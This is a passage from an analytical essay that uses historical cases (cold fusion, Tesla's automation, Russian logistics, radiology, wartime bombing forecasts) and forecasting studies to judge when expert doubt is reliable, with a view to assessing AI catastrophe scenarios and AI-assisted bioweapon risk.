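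Alain Charmeau, whose company ArianeGroup builds Arianespace's rockets, gave another reason against reusable rockets in 2018. He said Europe could count on about ten launches a year, so if each rocket flew ten times, his factory would build one rocket a year and then have nothing to do. His arithmetic was right for a fixed number of launches, but SpaceX created more demand by launching thousands of its own Starlink internet satellites, becoming its own biggest customer. It flew more than 130 missions in 2024, compared with about 80 orbital launches worldwide in 2013.

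The doubt hurt Europe, which in 2014 chose to build Ariane 6, a rocket that cannot be reused and did not fly until 2024. Bowles was right about prices, however. By 2024 SpaceX was reusing rockets, but it still advertised a launch for about $70 million, not $15 million.

### What the doubters had in common

Several of these doubters knew the old method well but were close to outsiders on the new one that was about to overtake it. British rocket experts knew cordite, Rutherford knew what charged particles could do, and Arianespace knew how to sell rockets that fly once. Small drones in Ukraine may be a more recent example. A reader should therefore ask what kind of rockets an expert has worked on.

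The most careful experts say what period their doubt covers. Becker wrote "at the moment" and Rutherford spoke of present means. People tend to drop these qualifiers when they repeat the statement, so it is worth checking the original wording before quoting an expert's "impossible" in a forecast that runs to 2050.

The doubters differed most in how they reacted when someone found the missing piece. Oppenheimer changed his mind within a few hours and Fermi in about a month. Cherwell still doubted the rocket after most of his colleagues had accepted it, partly because they kept giving him the wrong figure for its weight. SpaceX's competitors stopped calling reusable rockets a dream and started saying they would lose money. This may have been a sincere reassessment, but it let them keep the same conclusion.

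Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Fermi thought there was a 20% chance that fission released enough neutrons, and a 50% chance of a working chain reaction if it did. Together these give his 10%. Once experiments had shown that fission released enough neutrons, he should have raised his estimate to 50%, even though he had made no mistake before. Experts whose doubt depends mainly on one unknown should be ready to change their estimates sharply when it is resolved.

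This makes it useful to ask doubters what they think is missing. For example, Wilke has named the missing experiments on deadliness and contagion, so anyone who relies on his doubt knows which results to watch for. But those results may appear somewhere the expert doesn't look. Goddard published a paper on liquid-fuelled rockets in 1936, but Lubbock had to cross the Atlantic to learn about them in 1943.

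## Past cases in which insiders were right to doubt, or feared too much

People rarely remember when an insider's doubts prove right, as when a plant engineer correctly predicts that a new production line will start late. The cases below are among the few exceptions, and they show what kind of knowledge made the doubts sound. In the last case, the insiders feared too much and expected ten times as many deaths as their country suffered.

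### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Their cell was a jar of heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They passed a current through it between two electrodes, one of them palladium, and said the cell gave off more heat than chemical reactions could explain. The president of the University of Utah soon suggested that Congress put $25 million to $40 million into a cold fusion institute, Physics Today reported that year.

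Nuclear physicists asked why there were so few neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce helium and a neutron about half the time, and tritium and a proton otherwise. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), written by a panel of chemists and physicists for the US Department of Energy, calculated how many neutrons the reported heat implied. A fusion that yields a neutron releases 3.27 million electron volts (about 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules), so producing one watt takes roughly two trillion such fusions a second. Allowing for the fusions that yield tritium instead, each watt should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to give anyone working beside the jar a fatal dose of radiation within hours. The neutrons that Pons and Fleischmann claimed to have observed were a billion times too few to account for the heat.

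The panel considered such particles by far the most sensitive sign of fusion, while heat in the cell is hard to measure accurately. Many laboratories that repeated the experiment found neither extra heat nor particles. Some supporters suggested that the energy went straight into vibrating the metal, without producing any radiation. The panel answered that fusion would still leave helium or tritium behind, and nobody had found nearly enough of either.

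The physicists were outsiders to electrochemistry, and most of them could not have found a mistake in the heat measurements. But by calling the process fusion, Pons and Fleischmann had made a claim about nuclear physics, which implied a number of neutrons that physicists could check with their own instruments. The physicists stayed within their field by arguing only that if the heat came from any known kind of fusion, there had to be neutrons. Some AI scenarios allow a similar test. If a forecaster expects robot factories to double their output every month, someone who knows only about power stations can ask where the electricity will come from.

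The panel did not claim to have disproved cold fusion, because even supporters said that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so a failed experiment could not settle the matter. It favoured modest support for careful experiments but no special programme. A second government review reached much the same verdict in 2004, according to Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005). *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) describes a Google-funded search by several institutions that also found no evidence of the effect.

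In 2025 researchers at the University of British Columbia used electrochemistry to raise the rate of fusion in palladium. But they were also firing high-energy deuterium ions into the metal, which causes fusion even without electrochemistry. The process uses far more energy than it produces (*Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target*, Physics World, 2025).

### Tesla's Model 3 line

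Elon Musk wanted to build the Model 3, Tesla's first mass-market car, in a factory with almost no people on the line, because he thought people would slow the machines to "people speed". In 2016 he promised 500,000 cars for 2018, two years earlier than Tesla had planned. MIT Technology Review's *Tesla's Next Broken Promise* compared this target with what car plants achieve and predicted that Tesla would miss the deadline. A typical assembly line makes about 60 cars an hour, or about 250,000 a year with two shifts a day if nothing goes wrong. Parts shortages, breakdowns and design changes usually reduce that to between 100,000 and 150,000.

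Specialists doubted Tesla's method as well as the date. Ron Harbour, who studies car plants at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, said in April 2018 that the highest-volume plants he had seen often had more assembly workers and fewer robots (Oliver Wyman, 2018). According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein estimated the savings from automating final assembly, the stage at which workers fit the interior and powertrain into a painted body. Machines normally do less than 5% of this work. If Tesla automated half of an assumed ten hours of it, the company would save five hours at $30 each, or $150 a car, but would have to pay engineers about $100 an hour to program and maintain the robots. Fiat and Volkswagen had tried to automate final assembly and failed.

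Tesla built 260 Model 3s in the third quarter of 2017 and 2,425 in the fourth. In one week at the end of March 2018 it built 2,020, short of its target of 2,500. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Musk scrapped a "crazy complex network of conveyor belts" and wrote on 13 April that excessive automation had been his mistake. He also blamed part of the problem on the amount of new technology in the car.

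Musk focused on how fast a line can move, while people who knew car plants were thinking about how often it stops. Suppose a line has 100 automated stations and halts whenever one of them fails. If each station works 99.9% of the time, the line runs about 90% of the time, but that drops to 37% if each station works 99% of the time. A robot may be stopped by a crooked clip that a worker could push into place.

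The specialists doubted one date and one method. Tesla delivered about 245,000 cars in 2018, half of what Musk had promised, and just under 500,000 in 2020, the year it had originally planned to reach that number. Anyone who took the specialists to mean that Tesla would never build so many cars was proved wrong within a few years. Robots have also improved since then, so Harbour's remark is no longer good evidence of what they can do.

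### Russian supply trucks

In November 2021, Russian forces were gathering near Ukraine. Alex Vershinin, an American lieutenant colonel who had worked at the US Army's laboratory for supply problems, asked how far a Russian offensive could go before it had to stop. He was responding to war games such as one by RAND, in which Russia overran the Baltic states in three days. He thought Russia had enough combat power to do that but too few trucks.

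The Russian army relies heavily on railways and needs trucks to carry supplies from the last station to the front. In *Feeding the Bear* (War on the Rocks, 2021), Vershinin calculated how many trips a truck averaging 45 miles an hour can make in a 12-hour day. Loading, driving 45 miles, unloading and returning takes four hours, so the truck can make three trips. It can make two trips if the front is 90 miles away, and only one at 180 miles. An army with just enough trucks to supply it at 45 miles therefore receives a third less at 90 miles and two-thirds less at 180.

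Vershinin also counted the trucks in a Russian field army's supply brigade. It had about 150 for general cargo, and reloading the army's rocket launchers after a single volley would take 56 to 90 of them. He concluded that the army could not meet its needs more than 90 miles from its supply dumps without pausing.

Many Western analysts expected Russia to win quickly when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The leading Russian units advanced up to 120 miles in two days, used up their fuel and supplies, and then waited several days for more. After about a month, the Russians withdrew from around Kyiv. In *Russian Military Logistics*, Ti (2022) names poor supply as a leading cause of their failures. The analysts who were surprised were mostly insiders too, but many had paid more attention to tanks and troops than to supply.

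Vershinin was right about less than it seems. He had written mainly about the Baltic states and Poland, and he expected the worst trouble beyond the former Soviet Union, where the railway gauge changes, but Ukraine's railways use the Russian gauge. His calculations about supply by truck still mattered in Ukraine because the Russians had bypassed most of the cities that the railways run through, although they could run trains in the south, where they held the lines.

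He was also wrong about what would follow. In March 2022, in Modern War Institute's *Russia's logistical problems may slow down Russia's advance*, he expected Russia to overcome its supply trouble once the railways were working, and thought the operation against Kyiv would merely take longer. He had studied how trucks, roads and time limit an army's advance, but the outcome of the campaign also depended on Ukrainian resistance and Russian decisions. RAND researchers who cited his work made the opposite mistake. They blamed some of Russia's defeats on poor supply and judged that it could not sustain a long war under sanctions, but it was still fighting in 2025.

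### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said on stage in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to The New Republic, he thought it completely obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that the two other AI researchers on stage did not object.

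Hinton was an insider in AI but not in hospitals. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, says the idea of replacing the whole profession never made much sense. His company sells to radiologists, so he has a reason to reassure them, but anyone who has worked in a hospital can check his description of the job.

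The United States now has about 10% more active radiologists than ten years ago. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May 2026. Caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has expanded its radiology staff 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

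Hinton was much closer to the truth about what AI would be able to do. Wu's *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and put urgent scans first, and some that draft an interpretation. A kidney-imaging tool at the Mayo Clinic saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). But Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow the work down, because someone has to check for false detections. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and misjudged the timing, but he still thinks he was right about the direction.

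Rules also protect radiologists from being replaced by AI. The American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and nobody knows who would be liable if an AI system missed a tumour. These obstacles slow hospitals' adoption of AI, but they would not slow a terrorist or an AI system acting without permission. Radiology is therefore good evidence that AI changes regulated professions more slowly than AI researchers expect, but much weaker evidence that AI would fail at a step in a catastrophe scenario.

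### British forecasts of deaths from bombing

In 1917 and 1918 German aeroplanes raided London on sixteen nights, killing 270 people and injuring 818. Britain's Air Staff, the officers who planned for the air force, estimated that the raiders had dropped 21 tons of bombs, which made 52 casualties per ton. In 1924 they rounded the figure to 50 and assumed that a third of the casualties would die. *The Expected Attack* (Titmuss, 1950), a chapter of the British official history of the Second World War, follows this number through the next fifteen years of planning.

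The casualties-per-ton figure was poor. In *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss notes that 158 of the 1,088 casualties came from British anti-aircraft shells and a rush of people into a shelter, while another 123 came from a disaster at a single printing works. Across the whole country, the raids had caused only 16 casualties per ton. A fixed rate also made no sense for a long attack, because people would leave a heavily bombed city and later bombs would hit fewer of them.

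Officials then multiplied this rate by ever larger amounts of explosive. The worst raid of the First World War had dropped three tons on London, but by 1937 the Air Staff thought Germany could soon drop 644 tons a day on Britain. That year a government committee assumed that 60 days of bombing would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton, that would take 36,000 tons of bombs, about 1,700 times the tonnage used to calculate the rate.

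Over the whole war, Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on the United Kingdom, roughly twice as much as that estimate implied. Yet only about 60,000 civilians died, including those killed by flying bombs and rockets. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss puts the actual rate in large cities at 15 to 20 casualties per ton. The Air Staff also overestimated the speed of the attack. They expected nearly 10,000 tons to fall on London in the first two weeks, but German aircraft dropped less than that on the city in the entire war.

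Psychiatrists' forecasts were even less accurate. In 1938 a group from London's teaching hospitals and clinics warned that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant 3 to 4 million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions within six months. According to The Spectator (1950), psychiatrists found their consulting rooms deserted when the bombing came. They were experts on patients but had little experience of how ordinary people behave under bombardment.

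The Air Staff likewise knew about aircraft, but hardly anyone in Britain had studied what high explosive does to a city, because the government would not pay for the research. The Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute the Air Staff's figures, and by 1937 most senior officials in the civilian ministries did not know where the rate of 50 had come from. In 1938 the Home Office raised the rate to 72 after a few terrible raids on Barcelona. About six months later it received better evidence, covering nearly the whole Spanish war, which gave a rate of about 17. Titmuss could not tell whether everyone who needed those figures saw them.

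The planners had a duty to prepare for the worst, and the shelters and evacuations they arranged probably saved many lives, which is partly why the forecast was wrong. But the fear also did harm. Churchill later recalled that ministers had to imagine "frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter" if Britain quarrelled with Hitler. Officials also worried about coffins and mass graves but gave too little thought to people who would survive without a home. For every civilian killed, the bombs drove 35 from their homes, and the scale of the problem surprised the authorities.

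The fear of bombing was excessive for the bombers Germany had in 1940, but not for all bombers. In March 1945, American aircraft killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night.

AI researchers who warn of human extinction are in a position somewhat like the Air Staff's, because most of them know far more about AI than about the society it might attack.

### How much error a number can bear

The Air Staff, the nuclear physicists and Vershinin all had a measured quantity, but the Air Staff's judgment was still unsound. Soundness depends on how wrong the number could be before the conclusion changed. The physicists could have been wrong by a factor of a million and most of the neutrons would still have been missing. The Air Staff's casualty rate was about three times too high, and they applied it to an attack on a scale nobody had ever seen. Vershinin's figures allowed less error than the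 physicists', but he was describing ordinary trucks on ordinary roads, so he did not have to extrapolate far.

The sound doubts were also limited to a specific distance or time. Vershinin wrote about 90 miles without a pause, and the critics of Tesla's plan wrote about 2018. Hinton also deserves credit for giving a period, since nobody could have shown him wrong if he had only said "eventually".

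Hinton and Musk each judged a whole job by the part that machines do best. Radiologists and car-plant specialists also knew about the other parts, such as phone calls from other doctors and production line downtime. Outsiders can't easily learn these things, which is often the best reason to consult an insider about an AI scenario.

Wilke has said what period his doubt about engineered pandemics covers, but has given no measured rate of progress to support it. A port manager might say that in 30 years no strike, storm or computer failure has kept the port below half its traffic for more than two weeks, because the crews could always go back to working on paper. The manager's doubt is easier to use because we know when it applies. It covers the kinds of failure the port has already had, and it no longer applies if an attacker also keeps the crews away or if the port replaces them with machines.

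## What forecasting studies show about insiders and outsiders

Lord Cherwell was wrong about the German rocket and Alex Vershinin was right about Russian supply trucks, but individual cases can't show how often insiders' doubts prove right. That requires collecting a set of forecasts and scoring all of them, which a few researchers have done for politics, weapons, energy and global risks.

### Why famous cases can't give a rate

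Suppose engineers dismiss 1,000 proposals and 50 of these later work, so the engineers are right 95% of the time. Writers retell 20 of the 50 mistakes because they make good stories, but perhaps only 5 of the 950 correct dismissals, because a machine that nobody built leaves little to write about. A reader who counts the stories will find the engineers wrong in 20 of 25, or 80%.

Successful predictions also get attention selectively. In 2014 the press celebrated the accuracy of forecasts that the writer Isaac Asimov had made 50 years earlier. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, call those assessments anecdotal and say they know of no quantitative one.

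A complete list of insiders' mistakes wouldn't show how much to trust their "no", because the likelihood ratio also depends on how often they say "no" to things that really are impossible. Those cases are harder to study because there is rarely a date on which anyone can declare that an invention will never work. For example, nobody can yet score Smalley's prediction that molecular assemblers will never work.

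### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he spent nearly two decades questioning 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. For a typical question, they gave a probability to each of three possible outcomes, such as a country's government spending going up, going down or staying about the same. Tetlock scored about 82,000 of these probabilities for calibration and for how well they separated events that happened from events that didn't.

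On average, the experts in Tetlock's study did little or no better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a one-in-three chance. Simple rules that extended the recent trend beat nearly all of them. Specialists forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as experts from other fields, whom Tetlock called dilettantes. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own specialty.

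The study also allows a rough estimate of how much weight a confident "no" deserves. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that about 15% of the outcomes these experts gave no chance happened anyway. With three possible outcomes, the odds against an average one are 2 to 1. When an expert had ruled an outcome out, the odds against it were 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, so the likelihood ratio was about 2.8 (5.7 ÷ 2). An equally reliable "no" would lower a 50% estimate to about 26%.

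A metallurgist or a virologist should do better than the political experts did, because politics lacks the regularity and quick feedback that produce good intuition. The political experts' poor record is still relevant to steps such as whether a government would launch a first strike.

### Military technology over 20 to 30 years

Kott and Perconti looked for publications from the 1990s that predicted what military technology would exist by about 2020. They kept five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer, and extracted 81 forecasts. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air technology, and anything too vague to judge. They also removed caveats from the forecasts, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available".

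Ten senior US Army scientists then scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if someone in any technologically developed country had demonstrated a finished system, put it on sale or begun using it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

That is a good result for forecasts made two or three decades ahead, and it should make a reader slower to dismiss a weapon just because it doesn't exist yet. But a single working system earned the same score as a weapon that a whole army uses. Kott and Perconti were also chief scientist and director of the Army Research Laboratory, which benefits if long-term research looks predictable. They say their most serious limitation is that they didn't count technologies that appeared but that nobody had forecast.

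The scoring rule can greatly change how accurate forecasts appear. *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead were successful. It counted a forecast as successful only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a 20-year forecast had to come true between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti, by contrast, accepted any forecast that came true by its deadline. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. If so, an insider's opinion that a machine can work deserves more trust than the insider's estimate of when it will.

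### Energy costs

Forecasts about energy technologies are easier to score because the technologies have prices. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared cost forecasts for six technologies with the actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts were experts' earlier estimates, and the others came from formulas that the team applied as if forecasting from various past years.

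One formula was Wright's law, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If it falls by 20% per doubling, then ten doublings reduce it to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original cost. The other was a version of Moore's law, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

The formulas did better than the experts overall. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their middle estimates were closer. But both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The experts were therefore too confident and too pessimistic about physical equipment that many of them knew well.

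The choice of technologies may exaggerate that pessimism. Only technologies with an observed cost in 2019 were included, which ruled out any that had failed completely. The forecasts also looked at most ten years ahead. A trend formula needs an existing trend to extrapolate, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that experts are often the only source available for emerging technologies. Most of the machines in AI scenarios are emerging technologies.

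It may be better to ask experts to describe a technology than to forecast its progress. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site, which they can judge reliably. Researchers then look up how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen. When they tested the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Similarly, a plant engineer may know how much of a steelworks has to be made to order, even if they can't say when robots will build one.

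### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

These studies provide little evidence about superforecasters, whom Tetlock and his colleagues identified in later tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts the same questions about threats to humanity. They first forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

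By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

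Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't beat the trend rule either. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecast of no change would score well every year until a catastrophe happened, so these results are no reason to use either rule to forecast catastrophes.

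The table shows the largest misses the institute reports. It gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome for the four AI questions, and each group's median forecast for the other two.

| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | Higher score than expected | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | Higher score than expected | 7.2% | 25% |
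| QuALITY, questions about long texts | Higher score than expected | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

On average, the experts gave the AI results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups were far too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in all six cases, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A reader therefore can't correct for this tendency by always siding with one group.

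### What the groups thought about extinction

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. These are the median estimates for 2100, with experts judging the risk in their own field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
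| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. The similar ratios suggest that the gap has little to do with knowledge of AI. Experts with no special knowledge of nuclear war also shared most of the nuclear specialists' extra pessimism about it. For extinction by nuclear war before 2050, the median from experts in unrelated fields was about seven times the superforecasters', compared with about twelve times for nuclear specialists and about seventeen times for researchers who study existential risk in general.

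Recruitment may explain some of the difference between the experts and the superforecasters. The organizers advertised on a forum for effective altruism, a movement long interested in human extinction, and *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* asked applicants about their views on existential risk. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that, in its report, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. According to the report, the experts did not represent their fields.

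The AI specialists were also outsiders on the physical claims involved in extinction. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute lists the teams' main arguments. Doubters wrote that the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely challenging and that millions of people live in remote places. Others replied by pointing to bioweapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains.

Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive accounts for only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

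### What short-run accuracy says about long-run risk

The 38 answers don't show whose estimates for 2100 to believe, because the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero. A superforecaster's record is a good reason to trust their forecast of next year's oil price, but nobody has yet shown that this accuracy carries over to forecasts of human extinction. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such risks badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

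For the distant questions, the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. The participants who scored best gave lower risk estimates. That would be a reason to lower the estimate if people who are good at guessing opinions are also good at forecasting the next century, which nobody can check yet. Superforecasters also had an advantage in this scoring, because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, and they predicted other superforecasters' answers better than the experts did.

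Few participants changed their minds after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of being proved wrong. Participants who were most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The superforecasters didn't change their minds either, so the explanation may apply to both sides.

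Estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds, with examples of very rare events, the median answer was about a million times lower than when they asked for a percentage. By comparison, 3% is only about eight times 0.38%. Experts' and superforecasters' answers would probably vary less, but nobody tested them in this way.

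### Do people underrate software and overrate hardware?

The forecasting errors on AI and climate technology might suggest that people underestimate progress in software and overestimate it in physical technology, but this may not be a general rule. If it were, doubts about factories and laboratories would deserve extra weight, and doubts about what AI can do would deserve less.

In the tournament, this rests on 6 of 38 questions. All four AI questions concerned abilities that improve together as language models get better, so they provide little more evidence than one surprise would. The hydrogen and carbon capture outcomes also share causes, such as the price of clean electricity and government funding for green technology.

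Two older studies suggest that people overrate physical technology, as the rule says, but they don't show that people underrate software. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87 on average, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel judge 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had. A forecaster whose predictions about computers mostly come true has judged computers about right. To find underrating, the researchers would have had to count the advances that nobody predicted.

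Wind turbines and solar panels contradict the rule, because they are physical and forecasters were too pessimistic about their costs. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

The tournament's participants misjudged spending as well as software. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their expectations for spending on AI training with those of Epoch, a research group. Superforecasters expected annual growth of 6.4% to 11%, while Epoch expected 34% to 91%. Over five years, a $60 million budget would grow to about $100 million at 11% a year and to more than $1.5 billion at 91%. Much of that money buys chips and electricity, so part of what surprised forecasters about AI was how much physical equipment companies would pay for.

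How the questions were framed also matters. One laboratory can set a record on an AI test, but capturing a large tonnage of carbon dioxide requires companies to build and run many plants. Kott and Perconti's forecasts needed only one working system, which may be why even the physical ones did fairly well. For a step in an AI scenario, it therefore helps to know whether someone has to do it once or a whole industry has to do it every day, and whether the equipment is mass-produced, as solar panels are, or built to order.

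Forecasters have raised their expectations of AI since 2022, though perhaps not by enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups expected a larger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. The institute also asked for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The superforecasters were no longer the more sceptical group, since they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028 and the experts expected this by 2030.

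### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now serve as skilled outsiders. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that keeps generating new questions about the future, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training data. By mid-2026 several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on this test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

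The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters over the whole test. In early results on questions about economic and other data series, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

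The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. The institute has to extrapolate from them, which becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

AI forecasters are still useful for judging catastrophe scenarios because they can answer hundreds of conditional questions in an afternoon and give a second opinion on every step of a pathway. But they share the superforecasters' main weakness, which is that their track record comes from questions that resolve quickly. They also depend mostly on what people have written down. If a port's crews have an undocumented way of working when the computers fail, an AI forecaster will have as little information about it as any other outsider, and someone will have to ask the port manager.

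## Biology: what experts predicted and what the trials found

Tacit knowledge of this kind is also central to the dispute over AI and biological weapons. Sceptics say that most people who tried to make such weapons failed because they lacked it, and that AI can't make up for that lack. In 2025 researchers tested part of this argument by having novices work in a laboratory with and without AI. Virologists and superforecasters predicted the results beforehand.

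### The argument from tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University, has recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes. According to George Mason University (2024), she considers knowledge the main obstacle to making biological weapons, and thinks that even a thorough understanding of civilian biology doesn't easily enable someone to make one. In her view, that ability depends heavily on how scientists share their practices and learn from one another, and new tools, including AI, don't remove the obstacle, because they create problems that take new expertise to solve.

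The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* adds that organizational problems have held back states and terrorists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had money and members with science degrees, but its attempts to make biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. *Bio hazards*, an article on AI and biosecurity, reports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

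In a related criticism, Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, argues in *AI and bio threat assessments* that people who assess these threats look mainly at the technology and too little at how humans and machines work together. Many laboratory scientists agree with the sceptics. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* points out that instructions for most of the relevant work have been available for decades, and that biologists with years of laboratory experience see an enormous gap between having instructions and carrying them out.

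The sceptics have evidence from real programmes, which most forecasts about AI lack. But there have been few such programmes, and none had an AI system that could answer questions during an experiment. Sceptics who add that AI won't change much are, like Wilke, making a forecast about AI.

The dispute is also older than today's AI. In 2014, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* described an awkward choice for synthetic biologists, who were promising to make biology as predictable as engineering. Fulfilling that promise would make biology easier for outsiders to misuse. Synthetic biologists could answer that the work still required tacit knowledge, but then they would be admitting that the promise was exaggerated. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, from the same year, attributed the fear that biology was becoming easy for outsiders to a set of "myths". No amateur has caused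 a pandemic since then, so the sceptics have been right so far, although few people may have tried.

### What SecureBio says about learning laboratory skills

In their October 2026 essay, Jia and colleagues at SecureBio object that "tacit knowledge" has become a single name for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn, and they give a rough time for each.

| Skill | Time to learn it |
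|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring tiny amounts of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a documented procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
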